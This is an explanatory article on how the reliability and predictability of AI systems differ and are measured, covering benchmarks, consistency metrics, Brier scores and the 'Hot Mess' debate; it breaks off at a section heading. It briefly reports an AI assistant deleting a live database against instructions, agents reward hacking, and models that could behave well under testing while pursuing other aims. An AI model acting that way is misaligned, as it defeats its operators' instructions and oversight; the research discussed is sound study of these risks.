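# Predictability and reliability as separate properties of advanced AI systems

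## What reliability and predictability mean

Reliability and predictability are two properties people use to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is fit for use. A system is reliable if it keeps doing its job, and predictable if someone can tell in advance how it will behave or whether it will succeed. The two often go together, and people hardly distinguish them in everyday speech, but a system can have either without the other.

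*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test how predictable AI systems' errors are. It illustrates the difference between reliability and predictability with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other does better on average, but its misses follow no pattern, so the driver never knows when to step in. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge the first system safer.

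That judgement depends on whether a human can take over, because knowing in advance where a system will fail protects people only if someone can act on the knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each car meets 1,000 pedestrians, half of them after dark. The daylight car misses none by day and 100 at night, while the erratic car misses 50, spread evenly over day and night. The erratic car therefore detects more pedestrians overall, 95% against 90%. If a human driver takes over at dusk and misses 10 of the 500 pedestrians met in the dark, the daylight car and its driver together miss 10 people. The same handover leaves the erratic car and its driver with 35 misses, because the car's 25 daytime misses remain and nobody can predict when they will happen. Without a human to take over, the daylight car misses twice as many people as the erratic car.

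Cars on sale today show a weaker form of the contrast. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American Automobile Association, describes track tests of a driver-assistance feature that brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Each car approached a moving dummy at 40 km/h, five times in each combination of day or night and ordinary or high-visibility clothing. A Honda Accord avoided the dummy in all 10 daytime runs and in 2 of 10 at night. A Tesla Model 3 avoided it in 7 of 10 by day and 9 of 10 at night. The Tesla did better overall, by 16 runs to 12, but knowing whether it is day or night helps a driver predict what the Accord will do and hardly helps with the Tesla. With only 10 runs by day and 10 at night, chance alone could account for the variation in the Tesla's results.

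Evidence from real roads supports the day-and-night pattern more firmly. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared cars of the 2017 to 2020 model years with and without such braking. The feature cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight but made no difference at night on unlit roads.

### Reliability

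Engineers treat reliability as a probability. Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, defines it as the probability that an item "will perform its intended function with no failures" for a given time under given conditions. A statement about reliability must give the probability, the function, the time and the conditions. Adams's example is an aircraft navigation set with a reliability of 0.9991 over the next 10 hours of flight, operating as a named document requires. The set has 9 chances in 10,000 of failing during those hours. The 0.9991 is a best estimate, and Adams adds that a fuller statement would give a range around it.

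The stated time matters because products with the same average life can differ in reliability over a given period. Adams compares two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. One product is equally likely to fail in any hour it reaches, so its reliability over a 10-hour job is 0.905. The other product's failures cluster around 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 40 hours, so its reliability over the same job is 0.988.

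Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, describes reliability as the ability to perform without failure over an interval, which can be measured in operating cycles or distance travelled instead of hours. A companion entry uses the same word for the probability that measures this ability. For some devices, engineers count demands instead. Adams gives the example of a car's starter motor, for which the useful measure is how often it works when someone turns the key.

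Measuring reliability per demand suits AI systems well, since people mostly use them one request at a time. In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules written by a programmer, and a large language model is a model that works with text. An agent is a model that can use tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, such as changing code, searching a database or placing an order. A complete reliability statement about an agent might be that, over a month of use in a particular company's software, with customers writing in English, it handles 98% of refund requests correctly. The tasks, users, tools and surroundings in such a statement are its operating conditions. If the customers start writing in Portuguese, the 98% figure no longer applies, because the agent's reliability has not been measured under those conditions.

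The intended function is harder to define for AI than for a navigation set. Adams leaves the definition to the customer and warns that one person's success may be another's failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that sets out predictability as a field of research, points out that a general-purpose model has no single task and no specification to check it against. Someone has to choose a task and a standard of success before anyone can judge whether the model is reliable, and two companies that use the same model may correctly reach different conclusions.

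Psychologists use "reliability" in a different sense, to mean that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable in this sense, even though its readings are wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar property, outcome consistency, as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats a task, so an agent that fails the same task ten times out of ten is perfectly consistent.

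Weather forecasters use "reliability" to describe forecasts. In the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to checking seasonal forecasts from the British weather service, perfect reliability means that events given a 25% chance happen on 25% of occasions. The guide warns that this is a specialist definition. AI researchers usually call the same property calibration. A forecaster who announces a 20% chance of an unusually warm spring every year, when such springs come one year in five, is perfectly calibrated but gives a farmer no information specific to the coming spring. Zhu and Ebert, writing on how to verify forecasts, therefore separate reliability from resolution, which is how well forecasts distinguish cases that turn out differently. A statistician can correct poor calibration afterwards, but cannot add missing resolution this way. Reliability and resolution are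 both properties of the forecaster rather than the weather, so a meteorologist's "reliability" is closer to predictability, as the term is used in this subject.

### Predictability

Engineers define reliability in terms of a system and its conditions, but predictability also depends on who or what is making the prediction. Some phenomena look unpredictable until someone finds the pattern with a better method, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines predictability relative to a predictor with limited resources. The predictor may be a person, the system itself reporting its own confidence, or a separate model trained on the system's past successes and failures.

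The paper's example has six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%, so a test that reported only the average would rank them equal. But each car's performance depends differently on the bends in the road and the thickness of the fog. For one car, a simple formula that uses only the bends predicts performance well. For another, the formula needs only the fog, and for two more it needs both. Simple formulas fail to predict the performance of the last two cars even when they use both, and a more complex formula might or might not find a pattern.

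Predictability therefore depends on five things: the system, the predictor, the predictor's information, the quantity being forecast and how far ahead the forecast is. Changing any one of them can change how predictable the system is. A passenger who can see the fog but has no map will forecast badly for the car that struggles with bends, but will forecast well once given the map, although the car has not changed. The passenger may be sure that the car will reach the village but not know which road it will take. This afternoon's trip may be easy to forecast even when a forecast for next year's version of the software would be guesswork.

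The timing of the forecast also matters in practice. A predictor can judge a request before the system acts, or inspect the output before anyone uses it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that inspecting the output is easier, especially when the concern is safety. But inspection comes too late if the system has already acted and caused harm, as when a self-driving car has left the road.

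Because the two properties answer different questions, a system can combine them in four ways.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A pocket calculator, which gives the right sum as its owner expects | A veteran taxi driver, who arrives on time by a route no passenger could guess |
| **Unreliable** | An old car that will not start on frosty mornings | A lamp with a loose wire, which goes out at odd moments |

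If the taxi driver in the table is on time every day, punctuality is easy to predict and only the route is uncertain. More generally, whether a system will succeed is predictable if it always succeeds or always fails. This is why Pacchiardi and colleagues refuse to rank systems by predictability alone, since a model that gets everything wrong would rank first. Between these extremes, reliability and predictability can vary separately. A system that works 999 times in 1,000 is reliable for many purposes, but its users may be unable to tell which attempt will fail.

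Improvement in one property can even cost something in the other. In AAA's night tests with ordinary clothing, the 2019 Accord hit the dummy in all four runs, and the 2024 Accord avoided it in two of five. The newer car is plainly better. But the driver of the older one could have known that the brakes would not come on in the dark, while the driver of the newer one has to wonder. (Rabanser and colleagues would describe all this differently, since they count predictability as one component of reliability.)

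### What there is to predict

People who call an AI system unpredictable may mean any of several things, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging the others.

The most demanding forecast is of a system's exact action, such as its next word, next move or precise route. Many uses don't require such a forecast, and for some it would defeat the purpose. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes to be surprised by the wording. The company still wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade customers to buy.

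That is a forecast of whether one attempt will succeed. It needs much less detail than a forecast of the text, and it is the one that helps a user decide whether to hand over the request, check the result or do the work by hand. If a predictor can make this forecast dependably, even a fragile system becomes useful, because its operators can use it only in the conditions where they expect it to work. The paper calls those conditions the system's validity envelope, which for the daylight car is daytime.

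A success rate over many attempts is usually easier to forecast than the outcome of a single attempt. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster can predict roughly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses but cannot be sure of the next toss. Similarly, an insurer may know how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones. The rate is enough to set a budget or a premium, but it does not help someone decide about a single case. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an average score cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

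Forecasts of rates can cover systems that do not exist yet. Before an expensive training run, developers use the planned computing power, amount of data and model size to estimate how well the finished model will score on existing tests. But forecasters can assign a probability only to an outcome that someone has thought of, so a developer could predict next year's test scores to within a point and still be surprised by a new kind of behaviour. The examples in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* include language models with unexpected abilities and agents that engaged in unanticipated reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

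### How researchers study AI systems

Most published figures about AI systems come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models face the same questions. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually with one or more benchmarks and an average score. Reliability is a separate property. Rabanser and colleagues note that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one highly reliable within its limits. They point to the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

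Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system behave badly. The testers may pose as malicious users or try requests that the developers did not think of. Because they are trying to cause failures, the share of their attempts that succeed is not an estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter the same failure.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, with the aim of explaining or anticipating what it does. It differs from prediction in the sense used here, because a predictor need not know how a system works and can learn from past results alone that the system fails in fog. An explanation may also come too late to be a forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring a parcel to its destination. An engineer may be able to explain the failure the next day, but the paper asks whether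 anyone could have anticipated it before the robot set out.

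## How reliability is measured

Most benchmarks run each task once and report the average success rate. Two agents can have the same average and still suit different work. Suppose agents X and Y both have a mean success rate of 90% on the same ten tasks. X always solves nine of them and always fails the tenth, while Y has an independent 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

The difference between the agents appears when they repeat a task. If each agent tries one randomly chosen task from the ten five times, Agent X succeeds on all five attempts with probability 0.9, because its result depends only on whether the task is one of its nine. Agent Y succeeds on all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If one success in five is enough, Y does better, with a probability of 0.99999 compared with 0.9 for X. Researchers write the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, and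 the chance that all k succeed as pass^k.

The two agents also differ in outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and the agent's outcome consistency is the mean of these scores. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent X therefore scores 1.0 and agent Y 0.64.

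A statistician might instead divide each agent's error into bias and variance. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is always 1 and the average squared error on a task is 1 − p. This error is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², which measures how far the agent's average result is from the target, and the variance, p(1 − p), which measures how much its results vary around that average. On every task, agent Y has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so variance makes up 0.9 of its error. Agent X's results on any one task never vary, so variance makes up none of its error.

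| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All five attempts at a random task succeed | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Share of squared error due to variance | 0 | 0.90 |

Which agent is better depends on the job. An operator who discovers which task X always fails can give it to a person and use X for the other nine without failure. This doesn't work for Y, which can fail on any task, but if Y makes five attempts at each task and submits its most common answer, its success rate rises to about 99%. Repetition leaves X's rate at 90%. Y is also better when all ten tasks must be done in one pass, because it succeeds 35% of the time and X never does.

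### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Leading models score noticeably lower when they have to be right every time, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, so the Google researchers could check whether a model stays right when the details change as well as when it answers the same question again.

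The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required success across repeated runs and variants, the five models' scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model at 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

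A drop of this kind should not be surprising, because small error rates compound quickly. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent attempts succeeds on all four only 89% of the time. But the family score can't distinguish a model like agent X from one like agent Y, because a model can fail a family either by always failing one of the four variants or by occasionally failing any of them.

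The scores also do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built a family around a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so they left out the many easy questions that all five models answered correctly every time. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbols.

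### Consistency and robustness in agents

An agent's work can vary in more ways than an answer to a question, because the agent may take dozens of steps to reach its result. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures, four of which concern consistency. Besides outcome consistency, they check whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time, money and computing.

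Rabanser and colleagues compare the order of actions in two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer sequence. A coding agent that sometimes writes its tests first and sometimes last would score well for consistency in the kinds of action it takes, but badly for consistency in their order. The inconsistent order may not matter to someone who only wants working code, but it makes the agent's work harder to review or undo. Variation in cost is a more obvious problem. They describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make it impossible to plan a budget.

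Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change. The study measures it as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a cap of 1. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks normally and 72% after a change scores 0.9. An agent that solves only 20% in both cases scores a perfect 1, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it. Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change:

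- They made tools fail, for instance by timing out, with a probability of 0.2.
- They altered the format of data and tools, such as the names of fields or the style of dates.
- They gave each instruction in five other wordings, which the model GPT-4o had written.

The other five measures cover an agent's confidence in its own work and its breaches of rules.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles refund and booking-change requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Results still varied between runs, which they attribute to factors such as rounding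 differences and server load.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of the agent's confidence, so it covers more than how dependably the agent does its work. But outcome consistency on its own also remained low across the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to reach a solution and therefore varies more between runs.

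The study's public dashboard shows that consistency and accuracy are only loosely connected. On Princeton HAL's *Consistency on GAIA* page, agents with 34.7% and 71.5% accuracy both have an outcome consistency of 0.70. An agent with 20% accuracy scores 0.72, and one with 74.7% accuracy scores 0.64.

Most models were robust to failing tools and altered formats, although Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests cover only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice. Rewording caused more problems. On the dashboard's *Robustness on GAIA* page, one agent scores 1.00 for failing tools and 0.70 for rewording. Its accuracy on the original wording is 29.9%, so it solves about 21% of the tasks when they are reworded without changing their meaning. Other agents on the page score between 0.84 and 0.94 for rewording.

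Rabanser and colleagues accept that near-perfect models will be consistent, but argue that consistency is still worth measuring because current agents are far from that level on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. An agent with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, but at 75% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

The finding of slow progress has weaker support than the number of models might suggest. Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent set-up (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another set-up could produce a different profile. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Only 26 usable tasks remained, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score.

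Testing an erratic agent with five runs per task also overstates its consistency. Agent Y's true outcome consistency is 0.64, but five runs per task would give an average estimate of 0.71, because Y passes all five runs of a task 59% of the time and then looks perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that turning off deliberate randomness may also overstate consistency, since some agents need that randomness to reach their best accuracy.

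### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Outcome consistency can be converted into the share of error that comes from variance. If every attempt either succeeds or fails, that share is (1 − C) / [4(1 − a)], where C is outcome consistency and a is accuracy. For the two GAIA agents with a consistency of 0.70, the share is about 11% at 34.7% accuracy and 26% at 71.5%. The more accurate agent has a larger share because it makes fewer errors, while the amount of variance is the same.

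In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this share, which they call error-incoherence, to study how models fail as they become more capable and take on harder tasks. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They ask whether a failing AI system will tend to pursue the wrong goal consistently, which would appear as bias, or pursue no goal at all (a "hot mess"), which would appear as variance.

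To separate the two, the researchers ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The questions came from multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge and from a set of questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as its own survival. The models also had to fix faults in real software on a benchmark called SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

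The method used by Hägele and colleagues detects differences that a count of successes and failures misses. Suppose agent X always fails its tenth task but gives a different wrong answer each time. Its outcome consistency is still perfect because the outcome is always failure. On a multiple-choice test, the researchers would count those changing answers partly as variance. They would count the errors as pure bias only if the agent repeatedly preferred the same wrong answer.

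The researchers' firmest result is that, in every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. When they split these attempts at the median length, the longer half had clearly more error-incoherence than the shorter half, with almost the same accuracy.

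Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. They expect averaging to be impractical for agents that take irreversible actions.

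Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models on an artificial task, imitating a procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The paper also includes an earlier survey in which people judged the more intelligent animals, organisations and AI models to be less coherent.

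Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, sees a clear link between intelligence and incoherence in two of the three settings, but those two are the survey and the artificial task. The comparison that used full language models gave mixed results.

### What the errors imply about future failures

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal. They expect these failures to resemble industrial accidents more than an AI system pursuing an aim of its own. In a blog summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They do not conclude that consistent failure will disappear. If developers train a model toward a badly chosen goal, it may pursue that goal very capably, so they want relatively more research on reward hacking and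 on how developers specify goals.

RobertM (2026) disputes this inference in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that a ratio is a poor measure of danger. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent", while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so even an excellent player could look incoherent.

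Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure had always been about the make-up of errors, not their number. He would still prefer a model whose errors were mostly variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next. He also conceded that parts of the original blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it.

They also disagree about deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue other aims later. RobertM argues that the study rules out such models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answers that deception counts as bias in the framework, since a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. Both can be right, because the result depends on when the model is measured. Deception would count as bias if the researchers measured the model in situations where it acts on its own aims. If it behaved well throughout the tests,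 its measured errors would be ordinary mistakes, and the researchers could infer nothing about its aims from the share due to variance.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, questions the result on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The questions themselves would then cause answers to vary more after long reasoning, whichever model was answering. This is a serious problem for a theory of how models work, but it matters less to someone who wants to know when answers are likely to vary, because the correlation is useful for that purpose whatever its cause.

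Extending these results to future systems is harder to defend. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with a clear target, and they believe the training goal largely matched what people wanted on those tasks. They worry that where the two differ, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore good evidence about how the tested models miss known answers, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do if its developers had chosen its goal badly.

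### How many tests a claim needs

Benchmark scores are estimates, and a claim of high reliability needs far more tests than most benchmarks contain. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that such a claim also needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

Testers who see no failures in n tests can put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on a system's failure rate. If the system fails with probability p on each use, independently of other uses, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

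If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, the tests cannot rule out 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but a system that failed once in 1,000 uses would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to nearly 1,600 failures a day. Testers would need about three million tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the system fails no more than once a day.

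Some industries set targets that no feasible amount of testing could confirm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation standard for catastrophic failures, fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the same rule, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

Engineers can sometimes reach a demanding target by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. If an agent makes a certain error once in 100 uses and a separate checker misses one such error in 100, the error should get through once in 10,000 uses, provided the two fail independently. But Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the checker misses every error the agent makes, and the failure rate stays at one in 100.

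The 3/n rule also assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Testers could run agent X 3,000 times on the nine tasks it can do, see no failures, and still know nothing about the tenth. Repeated runs measure how consistent an agent is on a given task, but testers need new tasks to estimate how many it cannot do. An agent that solved all 26 usable τ-bench tasks could still fail on as many as 11% of new tasks of the same kind, however many times it had repeated the original 26.

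The bound applies only under the operating conditions of the tests. Pan and colleagues advise retesting whatever a new prompt, model or tool might affect, because a clean record from earlier tests may no longer apply.

Live use produces evidence much faster than testing. A service with a million uses a day reaches three million in three days, but any failures affect real users. The operator also has to notice each failure and keep count of the uses. Ten reported failures could mean a rate of one in 100 or one in a million, depending on the number of uses.

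## How predictability is measured

Researchers can put a number on predictability by asking how large an error the best available predictor would still make. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected forecasting loss that any predictor within a stated budget can reach. In symbols:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

The outcome, v, is 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails. The forecast, p̂, is the probability of success that a predictor gives, based on the information it has about the case. S is the loss, a penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome, and E averages that penalty over the cases the system will encounter. The minimum means that only the best predictor in the permitted family counts. The budget defines this family, for example by limiting the predictors' computing power, training data or number of features.

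Without a limit on the predictor's computing budget, the definition would be of little practical use. A predictor with unlimited computing power could work out everything a fully deterministic system would do, so the system's unpredictability would be zero even if none of its users could predict its behavior.

The loss also has to reward honest forecasts. Statisticians call a loss a proper scoring rule if a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, has this property. If the true chance of success is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². An honest forecast makes the second term zero, and the first term does not depend on the forecast.

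The paper's example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast is 70% on every toss, and its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25, and a forecast of 100% would score 0.30. More computing power cannot bring the expected score below 0.21, because the remaining error comes from the coin's randomness.

The same measure distinguishes the paper's six self-driving cars, which all perform at 62.5% but respond differently to bends and fog. Suppose for simplicity that every trip either succeeds or fails. A predictor that gives every trip a 62.5% chance of success has a Brier score of 0.234 for all six cars. If one car succeeds on all the straighter roads and fails on all the others, a predictor that uses the bends can score close to 0. For the two cars that simple formulas fail to predict, the score stays close to 0.234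 even if the formulas use both bends and fog.

A contest between simulated agents shows how much predictions can improve with more information. The agents had to reach rewards in a virtual arena, and researchers tried to predict which tasks each would complete.

| What the predictor used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The most common outcome, forecast with certainty | 0.453 |
| The average success rate of all agents | 0.248 |
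| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 |
| The agent's identity and three features of the task | 0.154 |
| The agent's identity and all recorded features of the task | 0.148 |

The three features were the size of the reward, its distance and its position. Some agents were much easier to predict than others, and the more accurate agents were not always more predictable. An entrant called Sparklemotion completed more tasks than one called Juohmaru but was much less predictable.

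Agents X and Y from the previous section both succeed 90% of the time. X always fails the same tenth of the tasks, while Y has a 90% chance of success on every attempt. Forecasts based only on this average have a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either agent. If the forecasts also use each agent's past results on each task, the best possible score drops to 0 for X and stays at 0.09 for Y.

This gives a direct link between predictability and outcome consistency. When a predictor knows an agent's success rate on every task but nothing about the current attempt, its best possible Brier score is (1 − C)/4, where C is the agent's outcome consistency. The two GAIA agents with a consistency of 0.70 therefore have a floor of 0.075. A predictor that knew only their average accuracy would score 0.227 for the weaker agent and 0.204 for the stronger one, so task histories could remove about two-thirds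 of the error. (The true floor is probably a little higher, since five runs per task make an agent look more consistent than it is.)

### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which are often useful to measure separately. For calibration, researchers usually group forecasts by similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. For discrimination, they use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

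A predictor that assigns a 90% chance of success to every attempt is perfectly calibrated for both X and Y, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives successes and failures the same score. With access to task histories, the best predictor's AUROC rises to 1 for X and stays at 0.5 for Y.

Brier scores are hard to compare between systems because they depend on how often each system succeeds. A predictor that always states the system's average success rate scores 0.25 for a system with 50% accuracy and about 0.05 for one with 95%, though it can't pick out failures in either. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, so an agent can score better just by becoming more accurate. Pacchiardi and colleagues also report Winkler's score, a version that adjusts for the success rate, giving 1 to a perfect predictor and 0 to one that always states the average.

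### Forecasts by people

People predict whether an AI system will succeed whenever they decide what to ask it, and studies from 2024 suggest that their predictions are poor. Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise two of these studies. Carlini found that people were only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance, and Vafa and colleagues found that people who had already used a model tended to overestimate how well it would do next, especially with larger models and high stakes.

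A system can be predictable even if people forecast it poorly, because the formal definition counts only the best predictor within the budget. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2024 study by Lexin Zhou and others in which people's judgments of a question's difficulty were a good guide to whether language models would answer it correctly. Yet people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot a model's errors, though a better predictor could have used it.

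*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests why experience with a model may be a poor guide to how it will handle a new request, even one that resembles its past successes. A model can answer one request correctly and then confidently get a similar one wrong, and a small change in wording or format can determine whether the answer is correct. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

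Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but people interpret this text poorly, according to *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). The 80 participants answered only 29% of the test questions correctly, just above chance, and none came close to moderate accuracy. Spending longer on the questions did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. This is indirect evidence about forecasting, because participants interpreted the reasoning rather than predicting whether the model would succeed. The 2024 forecasting studies tested models of GPT-4's generation, and people may find today's models easier or harder to predict.

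### Forecasts by the system itself

A model can state its confidence before it starts a task or after it finishes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested confidence stated beforehand. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and separately attempted the tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they could not. The experiment used only models without a reasoning stage or with that stage switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its estimate.

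When an agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues showed it the full record of its work and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that the result was correct. They chose this method because most users of commercial models have no access to the internal probabilities that other methods need. The agent's rating can help a user decide whether to check the work.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench but not on the web and file tasks of GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration can improve without discrimination because a model can become well calibrated just by learning its average success rate.

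The improvement on τ-bench also started from a low level. All the agents were still severely overconfident there, and newer Claude models had made only modest progress. For most models, accepting only their most confident results was no more accurate than accepting results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy somewhat by dropping their least confident answers.

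Errors in a benchmark can make a model look more overconfident than it is. If the answer key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked as confidently wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, predictability improved more than any other part of their reliability score, mainly because calibration improved.

A model's confidence can help identify where it is more likely to be accurate, even when that confidence is badly calibrated. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on estimating probabilities for individual cases without examples to learn from. Their estimates were typically poorly calibrated, but in many tasks the models were more accurate on cases where they gave more extreme probabilities. In those tasks, a user could reject the cases with middling estimates without treating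 the estimates as accurate probabilities. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the whole task, were a less reliable guide to their performance.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that training one model both to do a task and to predict its own success combines two goals that may conflict, so improving the model's confidence estimates may worsen its performance. The paper also notes that training on human preferences, a common way to make models more helpful, has significantly degraded their calibration in the past.

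### Separate models as predictors

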